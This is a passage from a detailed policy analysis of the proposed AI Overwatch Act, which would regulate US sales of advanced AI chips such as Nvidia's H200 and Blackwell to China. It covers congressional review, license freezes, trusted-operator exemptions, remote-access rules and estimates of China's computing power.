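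In 2016 the Senate declined to advance a resolution against selling eight F-16 fighter jets to Pakistan, but objections in Congress led the State Department to tell Pakistan to pay with its own money. The offer expired without Pakistan accepting it.

A chip review could have similar effects. To avoid a public fight, Commerce might reduce an order, add inspections or turn down a buyer before sending the notice. Khawam argues that the procedure would force an administration to use political capital on every controversial sale, even if Congress could rarely block one. That argument is strongest for the December 18 text, because the fast track would let senators force a vote.

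The chip review would be stricter than the arms-sale review in one respect, because none of the three chip texts has an emergency waiver. A president can skip the waiting period for an arms sale by declaring an emergency, as the State Department did for Ukraine and Israel between 2022 and 2024. Khawam considers it defensible to leave out the waiver for chips because it is hard to imagine an emergency that would require sending advanced chips to China, Russia or Iran.

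Giroti proposes a larger change to the arms-sale law, requiring a joint resolution of approval from both chambers before a sale could go ahead. If this rule applied to the 100,000 H200s, opponents could stop the sale with a majority in either chamber, instead of needing 290 House members and 67 senators. Congress would also have to find time to vote on every sale it wanted to allow, which could be difficult with 100 applications a year.

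### Informal holds

Most of the bargaining over arms sales takes place before the formal notice. The practice dates from a letter of February 18, 1976, in which the Defense Department promised Congress confidential early notice. Since 2012 the State Department has used a "tiered review", giving the foreign affairs committees 20 to 40 days to examine a proposed sale before the formal review period begins. Committee staff can ask for classified briefings, look into the buyer and suggest changes.

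The chair or senior minority member of one of these committees can object to a sale by placing a hold on it. The State Department usually waits until it has resolved the objection, but its inspector general confirmed in 2020 that this is a custom and that the department may proceed despite a hold. The Trump administration did so in February 2025 for $8 billion in arms sales to Israel.

Khawam argues that the custom has lasted because both branches benefit. The administration can change or withdraw a sale without embarrassing a friendly government, and Congress can influence sales without a floor vote on each one. Presidents also risk Congress tightening the law if they ignore its objections too often. After the 2019 emergency declaration, members of both parties threatened to remove the emergency waiver.

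None of the chip texts creates a similar system, and Khawam doubts that one would develop. The administration opposes the policy behind the bill and might see early consultation as another way for Congress to delay a sale. Without early consultation, the committees would have 30 days to understand a complicated transaction and, if they wanted to stop it, get a law passed. They might have to either allow a sale they had not properly examined or oppose it on incomplete information.

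This doubt is reasonable for an administration that wants to sell H200s, but it may not apply to every later administration. Nvidia would benefit from knowing about an objection before committing factory capacity to a large order, and a president might prefer a private compromise to a public dispute during trade talks with Beijing. However, Commerce would have to build the kind of working relationship that the State Department has had with its congressional committees since 1976.

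Writing holds into the law might not solve the problem. Khawam thinks holds are useful because they are voluntary and confidential. A law that let one committee chair stop a license would also raise a constitutional problem after *Chadha*, because the chair would be overruling the executive branch without a new act of Congress.

### The constitutional objection

In January 2026, Sacks appeared to endorse the objection that the bill would invade the president's authority. Supporters of this objection argue that the Constitution makes the president responsible for diplomacy and the armed forces, and that these responsibilities include decisions about selling powerful chips to an adversary. On this view, a review by Congress would be unconstitutional because it would take those decisions away from the president.

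Article I of the Constitution lets Congress regulate foreign commerce, which includes a sale of 100,000 chips to a Chinese company. The president negotiates with China and commands the military, and Congress could not take over either job, but those powers do not give the president control over every transaction that affects diplomacy or the armed forces.

The president's power to license that sale comes mainly from laws Congress passed. Khawam counts four comprehensive laws on dual-use exports since 1949, each of which set conditions on how the executive branch could use its power. Congress also granted the emergency powers that presidents used when the previous law lapsed. Congress can ordinarily attach new conditions to a licensing power it has delegated, or take some of that power back.

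The objection that the review takes the decision away from the president also depends on the version of the bill. S. 4456 would delay the decision and require certifications, but BIS would still make it. The House texts of December 18 and June 27 add a joint resolution, which the president could veto. *Chadha* requires that such a resolution go to the president, so the ruling supports the review's design more than it supports the objection.

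Khawam adds that no court has struck down the arms-sale review since Congress adopted the joint resolution. This is useful evidence that the branches have come to accept the procedure, but weaker evidence of how a court would rule. Congress has never used the procedure to block a sale, so anyone who might challenge it has had little reason to sue.

Congress has also overruled the executive branch on technology exports before. In 1998, in response to concerns about technology transfer to China, it used the fiscal 1999 defense bill to reclassify commercial satellites as defense articles, which moved their licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department. The law reversed a more permissive export policy, as opponents of the H200 decision wanted to do, but it is not an exact precedent for the chip review because it did not let Congress decide each sale.

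The documents could also cause a narrower constitutional dispute. All three texts require BIS to hand over its internal analyses and any alternative assessment by the director of national intelligence. Presidents have often claimed a right to keep internal advice confidential, and a president might withhold some of this material while sending the rest of the notice. The committees would then have to decide whether they had received the required certification and whether the 30 days had begun. None of the texts provides a way to settle a disagreement with BIS on either question.

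## The ban on the most advanced chips and the freeze on licenses

On the day it became law, the AI Overwatch Act would cancel every existing license to sell covered chips to countries of concern. It would then freeze new licenses for those chips until the administration had sent Congress a strategy on AI. Versions of the bill from January 21, 2026 onward would also ban licenses for restricted chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell models for data centers.

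### Canceling existing licenses

The December 18 text, the April 30 text and the June 27 amendment provide that any license issued before enactment for a covered chip "is terminated" if the buyer is in a country of concern or has its headquarters or ultimate parent there. BIS would not have to give notice or reasons. The clause would end the 2026 H200 licenses and any H20 licenses from August 2025 that are still in force.

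When BIS tightens its own rules, it usually lets goods already on their way complete the trip. None of the three texts makes this exception. If Nvidia had H200s in an American testing laboratory on the day of enactment, with the tariff already paid, it could no longer ship them to China.

The H200s waiting in Hong Kong are a harder case because they are already inside a country of concern. If ByteDance owns some of them, moving them to its own data center on the mainland might not count as a transfer to a new user. If a distributor still holds them, delivering them to ByteDance probably would, so the distributor would need a new license, which the freeze would block.

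The texts do not require Chinese companies to return chips they have already received. They also leave unclear whether the conditions in a canceled license, such as a ban on military use, would still bind those companies.

By December 2026, canceling the licenses would have cost Nvidia little in immediate sales because the company had already stopped shipping H200s under license. But Nvidia would have lost the option to resume shipping and sell whatever remained of the roughly one million chips that the ten Chinese buyers' licenses may have allowed.

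### The freeze on new licenses

During the freeze, BIS would have to deny every application to sell a covered chip to a buyer tied to a country of concern. The freeze would end 14 days after the secretary of commerce submitted the strategy to Congress.

The April 30 and June 27 texts add that BIS must deny each application "within one business day". This would keep BIS from collecting applications during the freeze and approving them soon after it ended. Companies would have to reapply, and the review by other departments and the 30-day notice to Congress would start over.

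None of the texts sets a deadline for the strategy. In the April and June versions, Commerce would write it with the secretaries of defense, energy and state and the White House science director, in coordination with the director of national intelligence. All of them work for the president, who would control how long the freeze lasts. An administration that wanted to sell H200s could finish the strategy in weeks, while one that opposed the sales could keep the freeze for years by not submitting it, without having to justify refusing any particular buyer. Congress could end the freeze only by passing another law.

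Congress would not vote on the strategy either, and the texts set no standard for how thorough it must be. A document that briefly addressed every required subject would probably be enough to start the 14 days. The committees could complain if they thought it inadequate, but they could not reject it.

### What the strategy must contain

The December 18 text called for a "national security strategy" in three parts. The April and June texts renamed it the American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy and require it to cover six subjects:

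- a plan for the whole government to win the AI race
- the consequences for American security and the economy if China won
- the effect on the race, on China and on American security if countries of concern had access to American and allied chips, chipmaking machines and components
- recommended changes in US policy
- the effect of chip exports on the military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities of countries of concern
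- China's production of AI chips in fiscal years 2026 and 2027, compared with that of the United States and its allies

The production assessment must also include an estimate, "to the extent feasible", of the AI capabilities countries of concern would have if they relied entirely on chips they made with their own machines. It must also cover whether China would "cease or reduce" its efforts to make and use its own chips if its companies could buy American ones, a question at the center of the H200 dispute.

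Sacks's case for the sales depends partly on the answer being yes, which the wording makes easy to defend because even a small reduction would count. Statements from China point the other way. Wei Shaojun, the chip industry official, told state media in January 2026, as quoted by Khawam, that China's "determination to pursue independent innovation will remain unwavering" even if it imported Nvidia chips. Wei would have had reason to say this whatever Beijing intended. Beijing's reported demand that H200 buyers also buy Chinese chips is better evidence, because it gave Chinese chipmakers a share of the orders.

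Commerce's answer would have no legal effect. Even if the department concluded that American chips would not slow China's chipmaking at all, the freeze would end 14 days later.

In the December 18 text, the director of national intelligence would assess Chinese production, including this question. The later versions assign this to the Commerce Department, which issues the licenses, in coordination with the director. They also drop the US trade representative and the Treasury secretary as coauthors of the strategy. Both officials take part in economic talks with China, so leaving them out would separate the strategy somewhat from trade negotiations.

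The production assessment could also become a reason for delay. Federal fiscal year 2027 runs through September 30, 2027. Commerce could use forecasts for the unfinished year or wait for the actual figures while the freeze continued.

### What "two-year ban" means

The April 30 text and the June 27 amendment set no end date for the ban on restricted chips. The two-year figure comes from the bill's definitions, which let BIS change the technical limits for covered and restricted chips starting 24 months after Congress receives the strategy.

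Bloomberg Government's "at least two years" is therefore more accurate than Axios's "two-year ban", but the 24 months would start only when the administration sent its strategy, which could be long after the bill became law. If the administration never sent one, BIS could never change the limits.

Even after 24 months, BIS could change the limits only under these conditions:

- The change must pose "no adverse impact" on national security.
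- Commerce must consult the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days before the change takes effect.
- By the same date, Commerce and the other licensing departments must update the strategy and send it to those committees.
- The Operating Committee, the interagency body that handles disputed license applications, must approve the change by majority vote.

The Operating Committee's voting members come from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, so Commerce would need the support of at least two other departments. The looser December 18 text had no restricted group and would have let BIS change the limits for covered chips after 18 months with only the committee's vote.

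A president determined to sell Blackwell chips could probably meet the conditions, because the departments answer to the president, and the administration must consult the congressional committees but does not need their approval. The texts also do not name anyone to decide whether a change would harm national security. The conditions would mainly require the administration to announce its plan a month ahead and defend it in writing.

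To remove the B200 from the restricted group, for instance, BIS would have to raise the processing limit above 36,000 and the density limit above roughly 22.5. The B200 would then be a covered chip, and each sale would still require certifications and notice to Congress. For a chip that Nvidia first marketed in 2027, BIS would also have to raise the lower limits that apply to new products. It might not be able to move the January 1, 2026 cutoff instead, because it can change only "technical parameters", and a marketing date is probably not one.

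The 24-month lock would also prevent BIS from tightening the definitions. If a chip outside the restricted group turned out to be useful to the Chinese military, BIS could not add it to the group, but it could still refuse licenses for that chip under its own regulations.

### A timeline

Suppose the June 27 text became law on December 21, 2026. The table compares an administration that sends the strategy in less than eight weeks with one that first waits for production figures covering all of fiscal 2027. In both cases, Nvidia applies for an H200 license on the first Monday after the freeze ends, and the reviewing departments agree by the deadline.

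| Event | Quick strategy | Slow strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses canceled; freeze and ban begin | December 21, 2026 | December 21, 2026 |
| Strategy reaches Congress | February 12, 2027 | October 15, 2027 |
| Freeze ends | February 26, 2027 | October 29, 2027 |
| Nvidia applies to sell H200s | March 1, 2027 | November 1, 2027 |
| BIS can issue the license | May 12, 2027 | January 12, 2028 |
| BIS can first change the limits | February 12, 2029 | October 15, 2029 |
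| Ban on restricted chips ends | No date | No date |

Even if the strategy were written quickly, no licensed H200 could leave for China for almost five months after enactment. Most of that time would go to writing the strategy and to the two reviews that follow, with only 14 days between the strategy and the end of the freeze.

In the quick case, BIS could first change the limits about three weeks after Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029. To loosen the ban while in office, Trump would need to send the strategy within a month of signing the bill. Khawam wrote in March 2026 that the lock would "run out the clock" on most of Trump's second term. If the bill became law in December 2026, the lock would probably last for the rest of his term.

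### The cut to 18 months

On July 14, 2026, Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who introduced S. 4456, announced that a version of the bill was in the Senate's annual defense bill. According to his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the provision affirms Trump's policy of keeping the most advanced chips from countries of concern and "extends it for 18 months". *Tech* (2026), a news report that his office reposted the next day, described this as shortening the ban from two years to 18 months.

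| Version | Ban on restricted chips | Earliest change to the limits |
|---|---|---|
| December 18, 2025 | None | 18 months after the strategy, for covered chips |
| January 21, 2026 | No end date | 24 months after the strategy |
| April 30 and June 27, 2026 | No end date | 24 months after the strategy |
| Senate defense bill, July 2026 | 18 months, according to Banks | Not given in Banks's announcement |

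The phrase "extends it for 18 months" suggests that the ban would expire. If the period began on December 21, 2026, it would end on June 21, 2028, and BIS could then license Blackwell chips without changing any limits.

But the negotiators may only have shortened the lock on the limits from 24 months to 18. In that case, if the strategy arrived on February 12, 2027, the earliest BIS could change the limits would be August 12, 2028, and the ban would continue until it did. Neither Banks's announcement nor the news report gives a start date for the 18 months.

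In December it was still unclear whether 18 months was the ban's minimum length or its full length. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on December 4 that the defense bill would ban the sales for "at least 18 months", but ended the article by predicting that China's opportunity to buy the chips would close "for a year and a half".

If the ban expires, an administration will eventually be free to allow Blackwell chip sales without acting first, but if only the lock ends, the ban will stay in place unless the administration acts. Either version could give Trump several months at the end of his term to allow sales, while the 24-month lock almost certainly would not.

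Banks's list of key provisions includes the Victory Strategy but not the cancellation of existing licenses or the freeze. If no freeze depended on the strategy, an administration that wanted to sell H200s would have much less reason to produce it quickly.

### Whether the ban should have a waiver

The ban on restricted chips has no exception for emergencies, and Congress would not review individual sales because BIS could not approve any. Khawam considers this the bill's biggest departure from the arms-sale law. That law also bans weapons exports to state sponsors of terrorism, but the president can waive the ban after telling Congress that a sale is "essential to the national security interests of the United States". That ban is therefore good evidence that Congress can prohibit exports outright, but it gives less support to a prohibition without a waiver.

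Khawam's main objection is that a ban reflects the threats and politics of the moment when Congress passes it, and can outlast them because Congress does not get around to repealing it. Khawam argues that the arms-sale review has lasted 50 years partly because it sets a procedure and leaves the outcome open.

Chips improve quickly enough to make this a practical concern. Nvidia's A100, one of the company's two data center chips covered by the 2022 rules, has a TPP of 4,992. The B200, announced less than four years later, has about seven times as much. If Chinese factories learned to mass-produce chips as good as the B200, a ban on selling it would cost Nvidia sales and deny China very little. The power to change the limits after 24 months partly addresses the objection, but only if the administration has sent the strategy and is willing to use that power.

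Supporters can reply that the ban applies only to adversaries, and Khawam accepts this as a reason to leave out an emergency waiver. The arms-sale law, by contrast, covers allies that might suddenly need weapons. On this view, a president would use a waiver mainly to get around the ban.

The reply is persuasive for emergencies, but the ban also covers some buyers outside adversary countries. Volvo Cars, the Swedish carmaker, belongs to Geely, which has its headquarters in Hangzhou, China. Under the April and June texts, BIS would apparently have to refuse a license for Blackwell servers at a Volvo data center in Sweden, however strong the safeguards. A future president might also want to offer chips in exchange for Chinese concessions, perhaps in an agreement on AI safety. A waiver limited to emergencies would not cover either case.

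Khawam would prefer to put Blackwell sales through the same notice and review as H200 sales, without an emergency waiver. An administration could then quietly withdraw a proposal that met resistance in Congress. Khawam also argues that a ban timed for review as Trump leaves office "telegraphs distrust and invites resistance". But Khawam concedes that relying on notice and review requires an administration that accepts congressional oversight as legitimate, and that the drafters probably thought they could not count on one. They had reason to doubt it, since the administration had banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July.

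The choice also determines which side has to win votes in Congress. Under notice and review, a president could sell Blackwell chips with the support of only 34 senators, enough to sustain a veto. Under the ban, selling them before BIS could change the limits would require a new law, which takes a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate.

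## Chips outside China: trusted American operators and remote access

The AI Overwatch Act would tighten the rules for chip sales to China but loosen them for American companies that run data centers elsewhere. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved a company as a "trusted United States person", the company could send covered chips to most countries without a license for each shipment. The company or a subsidiary would have to own and control the chips once they were running. The exemption would include restricted chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell, because every restricted chip is also a covered chip and the ban on restricted chips applies only to buyers tied to countries of concern.

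### The conditions for trusted status

BIS would have 90 days after enactment to ask for public comment and write the detailed rules. Under the June 27 amendment, those rules would have to include at least:

- reasonable security standards, covering the site, computer networks, remote access, and the repair and disposal of chips
- a ban on placing most of the company's total computing power outside the United States
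- a limit of 10 percent on ownership by entities based mainly in countries of concern
- "robust know-your-customer standards"
- a preference for chips and components from plants that support American chip manufacturing
- a yearly audit or attestation on everything except that preference

The December 18 text had the same conditions except the one on customers.

Suppose an American cloud company has 300,000 H200s in the United States and wants to install 150,000 B200s in Saudi Arabia. It would first check whether the destination is eligible. The June 27 text excludes Hong Kong, Macau and every country in Country Group D:5, the American arms embargo list. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* puts Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman in groups D:3 and D:4, which concern chemical, biological and missile technology, so all five are eligible. So is the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which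 BIS removed from those two groups in July 2026. Iraq is in D:5, so it is excluded. The December 18 text excluded only countries of concern, so the company could have installed the chips in Iraq without a license under that version.

The limit on computing power abroad is harder to meet. It counts total processing performance (TPP), so newer chips weigh more:

in the United States: 300,000 × 15,832 = 4.75 billion

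in Saudi Arabia: 150,000 × 36,000 = 5.40 billion

The company would have twice as many chips at home as abroad, but 53 percent of its computing power would be in Saudi Arabia, so it would fail. It could pass by adding about 18,100 B200s in the United States. The rule would push companies to build at home as they expand abroad. But it sets no limit for any one country, so a company that kept half its computing power in the United States could put the other half in a single Gulf state.

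The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had a similar program with tighter limits. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, some approved companies could place no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside a list of favored countries. They also had to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips from one country to another.

The ownership limit would rarely affect a company with Gulf investors, because no Gulf monarchy is a country of concern. A Saudi or Emirati state fund could own 40 percent of the cloud company. Chinese holdings count toward the limit, and the June 27 text closed a possible gap by adding the word "aggregate". If three Chinese investors each held 6 percent, the December wording could have treated each as under the limit. Under the June wording, their combined 18 percent would put the company over it.

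A Saudi partner could own the building and supply the electricity, but it could not own the chips. The treatment of joint ventures is less clear because the text does not define "subsidiary" or "control." If the American company and a Saudi fund each owned half of the business that held the chips, BIS would have to decide whether that business was a subsidiary and who controlled it.

How strict the customer checks and audits turned out to be would depend on the rules BIS wrote. The text names no customers that a trusted company must turn away, so the identity check wouldn't by itself require the company to refuse anyone. The phrase "audit or attestation" would also let BIS accept a signed statement from the company instead of an outside inspection.

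### What the exemption would add in the Gulf

In the UAE, several American companies already have most of what the bill offers. On July 10, 2026, BIS let Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries receive advanced chips there without a license. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), does not require them to keep half their computing power in the United States. However, the UAE reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

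The table shows where an American company would gain from trusted status. The middle column takes in the changes BIS made in November 2026.

| Site of the data center | License needed in December 2026 | License needed with trusted status, June 27 text |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Only for companies not among the eight | No |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman | Yes | No |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | No, if the company has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports | No |
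| Iraq | Yes | Yes |

The exemption would help most in Saudi Arabia and its smaller neighbors. Elsewhere, its main benefit would be permanence, because BIS can withdraw its own exemptions but not one written into law. BIS could still make trusted status hard to get.

The same July rule approved two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, but their approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless they become American companies. Even as American companies, they could not get trusted status while most of their chips were in the UAE. The bill directs BIS to consider extending the exemption to "certain allied countries", which the June 27 text defines as the countries in Country Group A on January 1, 2026. This excludes the UAE, which joined the group in July. Singapore and Brazil count as allies under this definition, although BIS put both on a list of diversion risks in November.

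Trusted status would lift only two sections of the export regulations: the general license requirement for advanced chips and a control on supercomputers and chip factories. Sales to companies on the Entity List or to military users would still need a license. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that the UAE rule has the same limit.

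### Renting chips instead of buying them

The texts of December 18 and June 27 require a license when a company exports a covered chip, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Renting the chip over the internet doesn't require one, because the chip doesn't move. If ByteDance's subsidiary in Malaysia tried to buy 10,000 B200s, BIS would have to deny the license. If an independent Malaysian company bought the same chips and rented all of them to ByteDance, neither text would require a license for the sale or the rental.

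The drafters knew about the problem of remote access. The December 18 text required the administration's strategy to cover "physical and remote access" by countries of concern, but it did not restrict such access. The June 27 text dropped the word "remote" from that passage. Both texts would require trusted companies to guard against "illicit" access, but renting remote access to a Chinese customer was generally legal at the time.

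Remote access was legal because BIS did not define it as an export. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the Washington law firm Wiley. BIS gave the 2009 opinion more than a decade before the first controls on AI chips, when rented computing capacity was much less useful for advanced AI.

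Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS did not estimate the amount when it announced its rule on the practice in November 2026, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted. Reports from the spring, such as one by Quartz (2026), concerned Blackwell chips that Chinese companies may have bought through subsidiaries in places like Malaysia, not chips they rented.

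A single large rental could matter more than the licensed trade. A foreign data center with 20,000 B200s would have as much computing power as about 45,000 H200s. That is more than four times the number of H200s that several large Chinese internet companies had each received by early November 2026.

### The BIS rule of November 19, 2026

BIS acted before Congress did, issuing an interim final rule that took effect on the day of publication, while the public could still comment. The rule requires a license for advanced chips if the seller knows they will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country, a group that includes China. Unusually for an agency describing its own regulation, BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written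 the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

The data center can be in any foreign country, because the customer's origin is what counts. The summary in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead places the data centers themselves "in arms-embargoed nations".

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis. That is a low threshold for a large AI developer:

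12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

TPP measures speed, so the length of the rental makes no difference. A Chinese company could rent 300 B200s for years without reaching the threshold. It could also rent 300 from each of ten unrelated operators, for a total of 3,000. The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a unit, but operators with no such links would count separately. Splitting the chips this way would seriously hinder training a large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but would hinder running a finished model much less.

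It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all Chinese customers together. Morrison Foerster describes computing power supplied to "companies", while Wiley describes computing power supplied to "an entity". If three Chinese start-ups each rented 150 B200s in one data center, each would use 5.4 million TPP, below the threshold, but together they would use 16.2 million.

The rule also applies if the use changes later. For example, if an operator imports chips for Malaysian banks and then starts renting them to a Chinese AI company, a later transfer of those chips could require a license. Operators already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts "commercial recommender" uses, presumably systems like TikTok's that choose what each user sees.

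BIS also added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would divert them. American companies building in those five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. They do not have to keep half their computing power in the United States, as they would to get trusted status under the bill.

BIS still regulates the movement of chips and has not declared that renting them is an export, but it now also asks what the buyer will do with them. Wiley concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old position without entirely overturning it. The rule apparently does not reach data centers in the United States, because a chip that Nvidia sells to an operator in Virginia never leaves the country. A Chinese company could rent that chip without triggering the new control.

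### The industry's objections

Industry lawyers have focused on the rule's threshold, its treatment of linked data centers and its effect on existing businesses. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider raising the threshold and the treatment of linked data centers in public comments by the January 19, 2027 deadline. An operator with sites in several countries may have to separate the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest, or risk BIS counting the sites together.

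The objection about existing businesses is the most persuasive. Morrison Foerster says that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. Operators could rely on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions. As recently as May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) said in guidance that bona fide data center operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop their ongoing activities. A government can more easily justify changing its policy for the future than treating customers' past rentals as suspect after telling operators that the law allowed them.

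The deadline is also tight. BIS's schedule for a disputed license application runs to about 90 days, which is also how long operators have to get a license, so an operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting when the deadline passed.

Some opponents wanted Congress to stay out of the matter. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, called for a defense bill without chip provisions, saying such provisions would harm the American chip industry. His column appeared on November 17, the day after BIS released its rule.

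### The McCormick language in the defense bill

The version of the AI Overwatch Act that Congress was considering in the defense bill talks also addressed Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers, Faisal reported on December 4. Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, backed that language. (Rich McCormick, who voted against the bill in committee, represents Georgia in the House.) The language was part of the package of chip measures that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

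The House had voted 369 to 22 for a separate bill on remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

The November BIS rule and the McCormick language differ most clearly in how long they would last. BIS can rewrite its rule after the comment period or stop enforcing it at any time. It stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it. A president who wanted a trade deal with Beijing could offer to drop the November rule. If Congress enacted the McCormick language, only another law could repeal it, although BIS would still decide how vigorously to enforce it.

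How much the McCormick language differs in reach from the BIS rule depends on wording that was still under negotiation. Faisal gives no threshold for the McCormick language, so it could cover small rentals that the BIS rule allows, or leave out some that the rule covers. Congress could also regulate remote access to chips wherever they are, which would cover data centers in the United States and avoid the argument over whether renting is an export. If Congress only copied the BIS rule into law, both problems would remain.

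The negotiators also had to reconcile the new language with the trusted-operator exemption. The June 27 text does not lift the November control, which BIS put in a new section of the regulations, so a trusted company that rented more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers from a Saudi data center would still need a license for the chips. But if BIS withdrew that control and the law had no remote access provision of its own, the company could ship Blackwell chips to Saudi Arabia without a license and rent them to Alibaba, unless BIS's customer standards for trusted companies prohibited it.

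## The arguments for and against selling AI chips to China

The AI Overwatch Act is based on the premise that selling advanced AI chips to China does the United States more harm than good. The administration and Nvidia disagree, and much of the dispute is over how many chips Chinese factories can make, how badly Chinese companies need more, and who would use them. When the House committee voted in January 2026, both sides relied mostly on forecasts. By December, nearly a year of evidence was available to check those forecasts.

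### The case for sales

The main theory behind the sales comes from David Sacks. As Khawam summarizes it, Washington is better off if Chinese AI systems run on American chips than if export controls push China into building its own. Together with what Trump, Huang and other officials have said, the case has four premises:

1. China will get computing power anyway. Kratsios made this argument about military uses. Huang's "nanoseconds behind" remark, which ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* describes as a claim about chipmaking, points the same way.
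2. Denial speeds up Huawei. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, their orders go to Huawei and Cambricon, which can use the money to improve their chips and then compete abroad. Wccftech reported that Huang called China's effort to export its technology an AI "Belt & Road", after Beijing's program of building infrastructure overseas.
3. Reliance on American chips gives Washington leverage, because it could threaten to cut off the supply.
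4. Revenue from China strengthens American industry. Trump said the H200 sales would "support American jobs", and Nvidia could also spend the money on research for its next chips.

It is hard to argue both that China has alternatives to Nvidia's chips and that selling them gives the United States leverage. If Chinese companies could easily replace the chips, a threat to stop selling them would have little effect. Sacks's theory is most plausible if China can replace the chips eventually but not soon, and if cheap access now would persuade it not to try.

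### The case against sales

Opponents of the sales point to China's shortage of computing power. McGuire (2025) argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and lacks only chips. McGuire, who worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, concluded that Chinese factories could not fill the gap because they lacked the best chipmaking machines. On this view, Huawei's weakness "is evidence that the controls are working".

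Mast also gave a reason to worry about even a temporary Chinese gain. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that because AI helps to improve AI, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead." John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, said that whichever country controlled the chips would "control the future of national and economic security".

Opponents also argue that sales to private Chinese companies can help China's military. Mast said that many chip sales, though not all, are military sales, and he described DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent as "direct contractors" working for the Chinese Communist Party. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) quotes a broader claim by Pottinger, that AI would determine which countries led "in virtually all technologies, military and commercial".

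Nvidia cannot make enough chips for everyone, so FDD Action argued that American companies should not have to "wait in line" behind Chinese ones.

### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is the most detailed public count of China's AI chips. It adds up chips from every known source and converts them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed on 8-bit numbers. An H200 counts as one because it calculates as fast as an H100, while an H20 counts as about 0.15.

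| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The count does not include the H200s that Washington approved in 2026. ChinaTalk also estimated how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and again got 2.8 million. Two authors made the estimates independently, but the close match may be partly luck, since both had to guess at important numbers.

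The figures for smuggling and rental are the least certain and come from simulations that repeatedly draw random values from plausible ranges. When news broke of a plot by executives at the server company Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, the estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000.

These numbers partly support the premise that China will get computing power anyway. More than half of the total came from smuggling and rental, despite more than three years of controls on chip sales. Chinese companies also found a new legal source in 2026, the RTX Pro 5500 graphics card.

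But the computing power China gets may not be enough. China's total was about 14 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk gives for the world's leading chip designers. The BIS rule of November 2026 also threatens the largest of the four sources, rental abroad. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems too pessimistic, since most of the data in a training run moves between chips in the same data center.

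### What Chinese factories can make

Estimates of Huawei's production differ widely, even for 2025.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025, all Chinese makers | 200,000 | | |
| McGuire, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | About 1 percent of Nvidia's computing power, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory |

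McGuire deliberately assumed a high Chinese output of 800,000 chips for 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time. The research group Epoch AI (2026) later adopted the same number as its estimate. Chinese production was therefore probably larger than opponents of the sales and the Commerce Department had believed.

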